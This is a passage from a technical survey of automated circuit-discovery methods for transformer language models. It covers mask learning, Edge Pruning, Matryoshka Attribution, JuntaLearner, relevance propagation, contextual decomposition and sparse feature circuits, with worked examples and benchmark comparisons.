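| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

For any fixed u, z depends smoothly on θ except at the cut-offs, so backpropagation can reach θ. The sparsity penalty uses the chance that the gate is not fully closed,

P(z > 0) = σ(θ + β log 11),

which is also smooth. Its sum over all gates is the expected number of open gates. The full loss adds λ times this sum to the loss on the task, and a larger λ closes more gates.

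Voita and colleagues found that nearly every gate ended up almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, although the penalty only pushes gates to close. They attribute this to the noise, which makes intermediate settings unreliable for the rest of the network. After training, they set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable.

With this method, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, were removed last. However, they kept training the encoder's weights while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could have taken over the removed heads' functions. The result therefore shows how few heads are enough after this further training, not which heads the original model relied on.

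### Subnetwork probing

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the mask and a small output layer for the task. They wanted to improve probing, which tests whether a model has captured some property of language by training a classifier on its internal activations. A powerful classifier may learn the property itself, even if the model never did. Training a mask reduces this risk because the mask can only remove parts of the model.

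Subnetwork probing puts hard concrete gates on the weights, neurons or whole weight matrices of BERT. The penalty λ stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half and then remains constant, so training can find a working subnetwork before the penalty starts to shrink it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the final step, in which a threshold fixes each gate at 0 or 1.

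Cao and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of BERT with random weights, to check whether the probe itself had created the properties it detected. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random one.

| Task | Subnetwork, trained BERT | Classifier, trained BERT | Subnetwork, random BERT | Classifier, random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 90.25 | 71.53 | 69.16 |
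| Sentence structure | 86.86 | 76.65 | 39.84 | 42.81 |
| Names of people and places | 87.94 | 84.80 | 30.83 | 53.25 |

The subnetwork did better than the classifier on the trained model in all three tasks, and learned less than the classifier from the random model in two of them. It remained accurate on parts of speech and sentence structure even with only 72 yes-or-no gates, one for each weight matrix.

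The control does not completely rule out invented circuits. In Conmy and colleagues' reset-network test, subnetwork probing was somewhat more prone to inventing them than ACDC was. Cao and colleagues had compared subnetwork probing with a classifier that adds its own parameters, which is an easier baseline to beat.

### Edge Pruning

A mask over nodes cannot separate the different inputs a head receives. Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts a hard concrete gate on every edge. During training, node i receives

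Σ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ], summed over every upstream node j,

where yⱼ is the output of j in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. This is the formula for testing a finished circuit, except that the weights can now take values between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.3 passes on 30% of the current signal and 70% of the corrupted one. The model's own weights stay frozen, and the gates learn to keep the KL divergence from the full model's predictions low.

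When edges are masked, each node needs its own weighted mixture of all earlier outputs, so a single running sum in the residual stream no longer works. Edge Pruning stores every output separately and recombines them at each input, which takes more memory than masking nodes.

Instead of a fixed penalty, Bhaskar and colleagues used a term that steers the share of removed edges, s, towards a target t:

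λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Gradient descent lowers this term by changing the gates, while gradient ascent raises λ₁ and λ₂ for as long as the circuit falls short of the target. For example, if s stays at 0.90 when t is 0.95, the pressure to remove edges grows at every step. The target rises from 0 during training. Runs usually settled slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final value above 1, which no circuit can reach, to keep up the pressure until training ends.

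Training with edge gates alone had difficulty reaching very small circuits. The method therefore also gives each node a gate and multiplies it by the gates on the node's outgoing edges, so closing one node gate removes all those edges at once. After training, a threshold such as 0.5 sets every gate to either open or closed.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. Unlike earlier studies, they tested the circuits on prompts not used in the search. On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. The table shows the KL divergence when each method removed about 96.6% of the edges.

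| Method | 200 training examples | 400 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69, so ACDC's circuits did worse than chance at this size. The gap was much smaller for gendered pronouns and for IOI with a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these tasks are simple enough for edge-by-edge tests and linear estimates to work well. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which corrects some of EAP's errors, so it probably overstates the advantage over gradient methods as a group. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied their method to a model with 13 billion parameters.

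### Noise in place of corrupted prompts

Edge Pruning still needs a corrupted prompt for every clean one. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replaced the corrupted activation with random noise. For a component with activation h, the rest of the model receives

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where λ is a trainable weight between 0 and 1 and ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as h has across the current batch of prompts. Here λ plays the part of the gate, not of a penalty. At λ = 1 the component is intact, and at λ = 0 its output carries no information about the particular prompt. The edge version mixes noise into each edge separately.

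The training objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. It maximises the information that the circuit carries about the model's output and minimises the information that the circuit takes from the full model. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so Bian and colleagues used bounds. The first becomes the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. The second becomes a charge for every activation that differs from pure noise. For a single activation that lies d standard deviations from its mean, the charge works out as

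−log(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²d² − 1] / 2,

and Bian and colleagues' penalty has the same form, with sums over all the components. With d = 1, the charge is 0 at λ = 0, 0.44 at λ = 0.5, 2.21 at λ = 0.9 and 4.60 at λ = 0.99. It grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so no component stays completely free of noise. The weights therefore do not settle at 0 and 1 as hard concrete gates do. To get a circuit, the researcher chooses a size and keeps that many components with the highest weights.

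On IOI in GPT-2 small, IBCircuit recovered the manually found heads better than ACDC, attribution patching and subnetwork probing did. On Greater-Than, it did worse than ACDC for circuits with few heads. Bian and colleagues think this may be because many different years count as correct, which makes the target harder to learn.

They also tested their own method with hard concrete gates in place of the noise, to isolate the noise's effect. On Greater-Than, the version with gates gave the correct years more probability in circuits of fewer than about 45 heads, but the predictions of circuits that small were far from the full model's in either version. Above that size, the noise version did better. Replacing the information penalty with the one from subnetwork probing made the results clearly worse except in circuits of fewer than 20 heads. These results cover one task and one model, and the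 experiments did not include Edge Pruning.

IBCircuit doesn't need corrupted prompts, which saves work but changes what the search can detect. The noise keeps the batch average of each activation, which contains whatever the prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over IOI prompts for this reason. If all the training prompts are IOI sentences, a component that only signals that a name is repeated could look unnecessary.

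### Matryoshka Attribution

Each training run of the methods above produces one circuit size, or a set of weights tuned to one level of sparsity pressure, so plotting faithfulness against circuit size, as in MIB, requires many runs. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains for all sizes at once and has no sparsity penalty to tune. Each of the n components starts with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows.

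1. Draw a budget k at random from 1 to n − 1, along with a clean and a corrupted prompt.
2. Find the number c for which the mask values σ(sᵢ + c) add up to exactly k, where sᵢ is the score of component i. A simple search by repeated halving finds c.
3. Run the clean prompt with a soft intervention, in which each component passes on its current activation multiplied by its mask value, plus its corrupted activation multiplied by 1 minus that value.
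4. Compute the loss. In the benchmark experiments, training maximises the logit difference.
5. Change the scores in the direction that reduces the loss, using the gradient through the mask.

Suppose that three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. The mask depends on the budget.

| Score | Mask value at k = 1 | Mask value at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
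| Total | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A larger budget raises every mask value but never changes their order, so the same scores have to work for both small and large budgets. The circuit does well at k = 1 only if the component that helps most on its own has the highest score. After training, the researcher sorts the components once and takes the top 10, the top 100 or any other number, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

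This nesting is an assumption about the model. If two separate mechanisms can each produce the behaviour, the best circuit of ten heads may not lie inside the best circuit of twenty. Some evidence suggests that the assumption does little harm. When Arora and colleagues trained hard concrete masks separately for many sizes, the resulting circuits were almost nested. Choosing the best of those masks for each size performed better than any single mask but worse than Matryoshka, and it took about 50 times as much computation.

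### How the first step recovers gradient attribution

At the start, all the scores are equal, so every component has the same mask value a = k/n. Write gᵢ for the difference between the component's current and corrupted activations, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to what it passes on. This is the product from attribution patching with the opposite sign. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then

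a(1 − a)(gᵢ − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average of g over all components. The average appears because the mask values have to add up to k, so raising one lowers the others. Subtracting the same number from every component does not affect their order. The first update therefore ranks the components as attribution patching would, with the gradient taken at a blend of clean and corrupted activations.

The budget is random, so a ranges from near 0 to near 1. Averaged over budgets, the first step combines gradients from the whole path between the corrupted and clean runs, which is a weighted form of integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove both results for plain gradient descent. The correspondence ends after that step because the scores then differ, and each component's gradient depends on which others have higher scores. Further training can therefore capture interactions that a single attribution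 pass misses.

### The benchmark score

On MIB's leaderboard, which uses the private test set, the edge version of Matryoshka scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every pairing of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%. Arora and colleagues also tuned and tested other methods on the public test set, including exact patching, integrated gradients and hard concrete masks. Matryoshka had a significantly higher CPR than all of them, for both nodes and edges.

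CPR rewards overshoot, and so does the training objective, which maximises the logit difference without limit. Training therefore ranks components such as the negative name movers last. CPR can exceed 1 by at most the CMD of the same circuits, so an average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6.

The compactness metric ignores overshoot and gives small circuits more weight. By this metric, Matryoshka was either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the granularity. Sampling small budgets more often put it ahead but lowered its CPR somewhat. The method finds good small circuits, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears on the leaderboard.

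### JuntaLearner

Matryoshka looks for components that are enough to produce the behaviour, so it keeps a set of components and patches everything else. JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead patches the set and leaves the rest of the model clean, looking for components that destroy the behaviour when patched. Each candidate component, usually an attention head, has a trainable inclusion score. Each training step has five parts.

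1. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to every inclusion score and taking the k highest totals. Heads with high scores appear often, but others still get a chance.
2. For each set, optionally choose some components further downstream as witnesses.
3. Run the clean prompts with the set patched to its corrupted values and the witnesses held at their clean values. All other components recompute.
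4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.
5. Adjust the inclusion scores so that sets with a large effect become more likely.

The method selects the k highest totals when it runs the model. This selection has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the update.

The set size shrinks during training, from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and from 142 to 7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can contain both a head and its backup, so they reveal effects that patching either one alone would miss. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that were merely present. Training moves to the next size when the leading heads stop changing or when it reaches the step limit for the current size.

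JuntaLearner ranks heads by adding up the gradients it recorded during training, rather than by their inclusion scores. Adam, the training algorithm, rescales each score's updates by the typical size of its gradient, so a head with a small, steady effect can end up with about the same score as a head with a much larger effect. Before adding up the gradients, JuntaLearner gives each step roughly equal weight and limits a head's contribution in any one step to three times that head's median. This prevents a head from reaching the top because of a single step in which it was drawn as part of a lucky combination of heads.

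### What pinning witnesses changes

Witnesses keep backups outside the patched set from responding to the patch. In the IOI circuit, this gives the primary name movers a larger effect than their backups (1.16 versus 0.60), whereas without witnesses their effect is smaller (0.14 versus 0.74).

Researchers seldom know in advance which components are the backups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over random choices of witnesses. In training, this helped less than the IOI example suggests. They fitted a statistical model to 572 training configurations to estimate how each setting affected faithfulness, kill (the damage from patching the circuit) and net (kill minus the average damage to other tasks). Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Of these effects, only the drops in kill and faithfulness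 on Qwen3 exceeded one standard deviation of the estimate.

The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses. A likely reason is that drawing sets already has part of the same effect, since a primary head and its backup will sometimes fall into the same set. Shrinking the sets improved all three measures on all three models compared with training on single heads, but each estimated gain was smaller than one standard deviation, so the evidence for shrinking is also modest.

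The table shows average results for five tasks on each of the three models. The circuit recognition score (CRS) summarises each measure over circuit sizes. The last column gives the lowest net score on any task. The rankings for exact patching and EAP-IG use signed scores.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
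| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The scores in the first row are biased upward, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used those same scores to choose the settings. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs about as well as exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions. It did better than exact patching on Llama, the largest of the three models. It also does better than Matryoshka on kill and net, but the two are nearly equal in faithfulness.

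### The dispute over Matryoshka's lead

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran JuntaLearner on MIB's twelve model-task pairs and compared it with the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. They summed 1 minus CMD over the twelve pairs, so higher is better and a perfect score is 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka 1.0, which correspond to average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92.

By this measure, Matryoshka would be worse than the random circuits in MIB, which scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Its ranking could still be informative, because CMD also penalizes overshoot. If a circuit's logit difference is three times the model's between 10% and 50% of the components, that range alone adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to CMD, even if all the right components were included much earlier. Matryoshka's average faithfulness rose earlier than JuntaLearner's on these pairings, and it had the higher CRS for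 faithfulness. Its higher CPR came mostly from overshoot.

| Measure on the MIB pairings | Method with the better result |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness by CPR | Matryoshka |
| Faithfulness by CRS | Matryoshka |
| Faithfulness by CMD | JuntaLearner |
| Kill and net, by all three summaries | JuntaLearner |

Both results can be correct, because each method does best on the measures closest to its own training. Matryoshka learns which components to keep when everything else is patched, while JuntaLearner learns which components to patch. Matryoshka's overshoot is a drawback when the goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour as it is, but its early rise matters more when the goal is to find a few components that can produce the right answer.

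The comparison is also limited to circuits made of whole nodes on the public test set, while the leaderboard score of 5.6 is for circuits made of edges on the private one. JuntaLearner had one training run per pairing and no tuning for individual tasks. The lack of tuning makes its CMD more impressive, but with only one run per pairing, the variation between runs is unknown. The kill and net scores cover only attention heads, and some are based on as few as 17 test pairs. Matryoshka's algorithm also works with other loss functions, so training it to minimise KL divergence would directly test how much of the overshoot comes from the method and how much from maximising the logit difference.

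## Relevance propagation and decomposition methods

Training a mask takes hundreds or thousands of steps for each behaviour. Like attribution patching, relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, but it changes the rules of that pass so that non-linear parts of the network distort the scores less. Decomposition methods use no gradients. They split activations into parts and calculate how much each part contributes to the network's next computations.

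### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015 and originally explained which pixels had led an image classifier to its decision. It starts from the value of the metric at the output, calls this value relevance, and distributes it backward one layer at a time. An activation aᵢ receives

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ρᵢ,

where the propagation coefficient ρᵢ takes the place of the gradient. The rules aim to conserve the total, so the relevance in each layer should add up to the value of the metric.

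In a linear layer without a constant term, multiplying each activation by its ordinary gradient gives relevance scores that add up to the metric's value. For example, if the metric is 2a₁ − a₂ and the activations are 5 and 4, their relevance scores are 10 and −4, which sum to 6.

Non-linear steps break the rule that attributions sum to the metric. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the metric is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so multiplying each activation by its gradient gives attributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0. LRP treats the length as a constant, so the coefficients are (0.2, 0) and the attributions sum to 0.6.

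### The rules of RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put these coefficients into the formula for attribution patching:

RelP score = (a′ − a) · ρ,

where a and a′ are again the clean and corrupted activations. RelP (relevance patching) takes the same three passes as attribution patching, but its backward pass follows a separate rule for each non-linear operation.

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
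|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the scaling factor as a constant |
| Activation function, such as GELU, which computes x · Φ(x) | Treat the gate Φ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two signals | Halve the gradient to each factor |

The last rule applies to models such as Llama and Qwen, whose MLP blocks multiply two signals computed from the same input. For a product z = xy with x = 3 and y = 4, the gradients are 4 and 3. Multiplying each by its activation gives 12 for x and 12 for y, twice the value of z. In general,

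x · ∂z/∂x + y · ∂z/∂y = xy + yx = 2z.

Halving both gradients gives each factor a relevance of 6 and restores the total of 12. Without this rule, relevance would double at every such block, so a path through ten blocks would multiply it by 1,024. Arora and colleagues prove that the same holds for the whole MLP block when the gate is a constant.

### Where the rules misstate the computation

Conservation applies to the activation multiplied by the coefficient ρ, but RelP multiplies ρ by the difference in activation between two prompts. Suppose x = 3 and y = 4 are multiplied together. If the corrupted prompt changes only x, from 3 to 0, the product falls by 12, but splitting relevance equally between the two factors gives a score of −3 × 2 = −6. The equal split gives the right total if both factors fall to zero.

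The rule for activation functions has a similar limit. Because GELU(0) = 0, the gate Φ(x) is the average slope of GELU between 0 and x. The rule's estimate is therefore exact when the corrupted value is 0, but not in general.

| Clean input | Corrupted input | True change in GELU | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| −0.75 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
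| −3 | 2 | 1.96 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the neuron is almost inactive on the clean prompt and active on the corrupted one, and both methods miss it.

Freezing the normalisation scale can also make RelP's predictions wrong. Doubling the vector (3, 4) does not change the normalised result, but RelP would predict that the metric rises by 0.6.

Freezing the attention weights affects circuits most, because it removes every effect that works by changing where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, so that path would score exactly zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but did not use it in their experiments. Arora and colleagues did, so the two sets of results come from different versions of the method.

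### RelP's accuracy

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had the two names swapped. The table gives the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
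| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

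RelP corrects the failures that Nanda found in the residual stream and the first MLP block of GPT-2 small. It adds little for attention outputs, where attribution patching was usually accurate. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP came closer to exact patching than attribution patching did, but was still far from it. One large model is not enough to tell whether size is the cause, but the strong results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The correlations also come from a single task, and they do not measure whether the estimates have the right overall size.

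Arora and colleagues tested RelP on MIB by replacing the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG-inputs with RelP's coefficients and running both methods on Llama 3.1. They report that RelP had the best CMD of the attribution methods. There was little room for improvement, since plain EAP already averaged 0.08 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.10, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. They reported only the best RelP variant, which favours the method. They mainly used RelP to find circuits of individual neurons.

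### Contextual decomposition for transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces CD-T, which works through the forward pass rather than changing the backward pass as RelP does. CD-T writes every activation as a sum β + γ, where β is the relevant part and γ the irrelevant part. To test a head, it sets β to the head's output minus its average output over a reference set of prompts, and γ to that average. It then carries both parts through the later layers.

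A linear layer with weights W turns β into Wβ and γ into Wγ, and CD-T divides any constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. In attention, only products of relevant parts go into β, and everything else goes into γ. The two parts therefore add up to the true activation.

The search uses these splits to work back from the output:

1. Take the output as the target and measure the relevance of every earlier head to it.
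2. Add the most relevant heads to the circuit and prune those that it does not need.
3. Make the selected heads the new targets and measure the relevance of the heads before them. For a target inside the network, relevance is the size of β divided by the size of γ.
4. Stop when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

CD-T doesn't use gradients, so it can still be used where the metric is flat. It doesn't need a matched corrupted prompt for each clean one, but it does need a suitable reference set, which has to be chosen just as it does for mean ablation. It can also treat each head at each token position as a separate node.

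Hsu and colleagues describe the equations as free of approximation. This is true of the sum β + γ, but the division between β and γ is a convention. For example, if a key of 4 contains a relevant part of 1 and a query of 3 contains a relevant part of 2, their product is 12, and CD-T counts 1 × 2 = 2 of it as relevant. Removing the relevant parts would leave 3 × 1 = 3, so the effect measured by ablation would be 9. The difference of 7 comes from the products of one relevant and one irrelevant part.

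The split can also understate what a head copies. If the relevant part reaches a later head only through a value, all the relevant attention scores are 0, and the softmax turns them into equal weights. With 20 tokens to attend to, CD-T gives the relevant value a weight of 0.05, even if the head's actual attention weight on that token is 0.99.

CD-T still did well on IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. It averaged 0.97 at separating the heads of the manual circuits from the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours and was no more accurate. EAP was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on IOI and Greater-Than. CD-T was especially good at finding the negative and backup name movers, probably because its relevance score for targets inside the network ignores the direction of a contribution. This also means that the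 score does not show whether a head helps or hurts.

CD-T also reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer nodes than EAP on all three tasks, although manual circuits of the same size were more faithful than either method's. Its best IOI circuit had 0.4% of the nodes, counting each position separately, but its best docstring circuit had 31.3% of the heads. Hsu and colleagues did not test EAP-IG or any circuits with MLP blocks, and they had to tune settings such as the number of heads selected in each round.

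### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, need neither a corrupted prompt nor a reference set. Their nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token and layer, and their edges are the vectors that attention heads, MLP blocks and the stream itself add to the next state. If a state y is the sum of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, the importance of each vector depends on how close it lies to the sum:

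proximity(zⱼ) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖)

importance(zⱼ) = proximity(zⱼ) / Σ proximity(zₖ), summed over all the vectors k,

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, three vectors add up to y = (4, 2), which has a size of 6.

| Vector | Distance from y | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| (0, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

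The search starts from the final state at the last token, keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold such as 0.03, and repeats this for the states those edges come from. One forward pass provides all the importance values. On 50 IOI prompts, the method took 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. Because the method changes no activations, it does not trigger self-repair.

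These savings depend on the assumption that a vector matters if it makes up much of the sum. The third vector in the example has zero importance because it points against the sum, although removing it would change the state. A large vector that is irrelevant to the answer can score highly, because the calculation doesn't use the metric. The method also treats attention weights as constants, so it ignores how an S-inhibition head changes where the name movers attend, although the head can still enter a route if its output is large.

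In GPT-2 small, the routes for IOI contained most of the heads in the manual circuit and several others that appeared on almost every prompt. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting prompts with three different names, these generic heads disappeared, along with the previous token heads, which the model used on both kinds of prompt. Isolating task-specific components therefore still requires a second set of prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied the method to multilingual models, likewise reports that it tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than patching.

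Information flow routes also score poorly on MIB. On Llama 3.1, they had a CMD of 0.83 on IOI, worse than the 0.74 of random circuits, and 0.48 on multiple choice, where EAP scored 0.09. They did better on arithmetic, with 0.22. The method is more useful for surveying ordinary text, where no matched prompts exist. Ferrando and Voita applied it to Llama 2 7B on 1,000 web sentences and found that heads attending to the previous token were almost always the most important in their layers.

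### Spectral Circuit Analysis

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA) in *Beyond Patching*. They replace the corrupted prompt with paraphrases, assuming that gradients from different wordings of one prompt share the task-relevant directions and differ mainly in noise. They take these gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations.

1. For each of 100 prompts, compute the gradient of the task loss on five paraphrases and average the results.
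2. Group the weights into blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer. For each block, put the 100 averaged gradients into a matrix.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how much of the gradients lies along each. Keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of the total squared size.
4. Score each head or MLP weight matrix as

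score = coherence of the block × share of the unit.

A unit's share is the sum of its squared entries in the kept directions, divided by its number of weights. Coherence measures how well the block's 100 gradients agree in direction. It is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out.

Every kept direction counts equally toward a head's share. Suppose a block has three heads with one weight each, and SCA keeps the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The heads' shares are 0.64, 0.36 and 1, so the third head ranks first even if its direction accounts for only 10% of the total squared size. The units also leave out the query and key weights, so a head's score does not directly reflect how the head computes its attention pattern.

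The experimenters tested SCA on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and concluded that it matched or exceeded the EAP methods. They patched the top-ranked attention heads with corrupted activations and measured how much of the behaviour remained. On the six GPT-2 tasks presented in most detail, SCA performed similarly to or better than EAP and EAP-IG. It was ahead of both within the first ten heads on four of these tasks: coloured objects, capitals, gender bias and one version of subject-verb agreement. Ranking the same gradients by size or by agreement in direction did worse on all six, which suggests that the decomposition itself helps.

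On IOI, all ten of SCA's top-ranked heads belonged to the 26-head manual circuit. The same was true of EAP-IG's top ten, so SCA's advantage there is that it needs no corrupted prompts. SCA still needs paraphrases that preserve the task, and a right and a wrong answer to define the loss. Its 500 backward passes also produce gradients for the weights, which take far more memory than activation gradients in a large model. The patching test resembles the kill score, so it does not show whether the selected heads can produce the behaviour on their own.

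## Circuits over sparse features and neurons

Attention heads and MLP blocks are large enough to perform several unrelated functions, so knowing that one belongs to a circuit often reveals little about what it contributes. Sparse features and individual MLP neurons are smaller units that may each have a single function. The gradient-based search works in much the same way on these smaller units. The main difference between features and neurons is that neurons are already part of the model, while features come from an auxiliary network that researchers must first train.

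### Why one unit can serve many functions

An attention head can write different vectors into the residual stream for different kinds of text. Patching the head replaces the whole vector, so the search cannot isolate which part mattered. Single neurons are smaller units, but using them may not solve this problem because many also respond to unrelated concepts. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

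Suppose a two-dimensional activation has to represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 3, the activation is (3, 0). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 3, −1.5 and −1.5, and discarding negative values leaves only the first concept. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. But the first coordinate changes with all three concepts, so a circuit made of coordinates cannot separate them.

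A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from a large sample of activations. It writes each activation x as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, summed over all features i,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features miss. Training keeps the error small and penalises feature activity, so most features are zero on any given token. A transcoder also has sparse features, but it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It can therefore stand in for the block's computation, whereas an SAE only describes the result.

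### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. The reconstruction errors accounted for roughly 1–15% of the variance in the activations. The method keeps each error as a separate node, so the features and error add up exactly to the original activation and the model's output does not change. The search has four steps.

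1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and split every activation into features and an error. Each feature or error at a token position is a node.
2. Estimate the effect of patching each node from the gradient.
3. Keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.1.
4. Estimate the effect of each edge in the same way and keep those above a second threshold, such as 0.01.

By the chain rule, the first-order score of a feature is

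(fᵢ′ − fᵢ) · (vᵢ · ∇ₓm),

where fᵢ and fᵢ′ are its clean and corrupted activations. If a feature falls from 3 to 0 and each unit along its direction raises the metric by 0.6, the score is −1.8. In their experiments, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps, because the plain estimate was again unreliable in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

An edge from u to d has the score

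(u′ − u) · (∂d/∂u) · (∂m/∂d).

The edge from u to d scores −2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4 if u falls by 2, d changes by 0.5 per unit of u, and the metric changes by 0.4 per unit of d. A state of the residual stream affects the next state both directly and through the attention and MLP blocks in between. The method subtracts the indirect effect from the direct edge's score to avoid counting it twice.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

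| Construction | Clean prompt | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | "are" |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | "like" |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | "does" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | "have" |

On average, circuits of sparse features needed fewer than 100 nodes to recover most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. Ablating a few feature nodes was enough to remove the behaviour, but removing it by ablating neurons required hundreds. In this comparison, a "neuron" was one coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream.

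The figures make the features look somewhat better than they are, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, the circuits' maximum faithfulness dropped sharply. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs reduced it less. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because features in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test prompts contained words that were absent from the prompts used to find the circuits.

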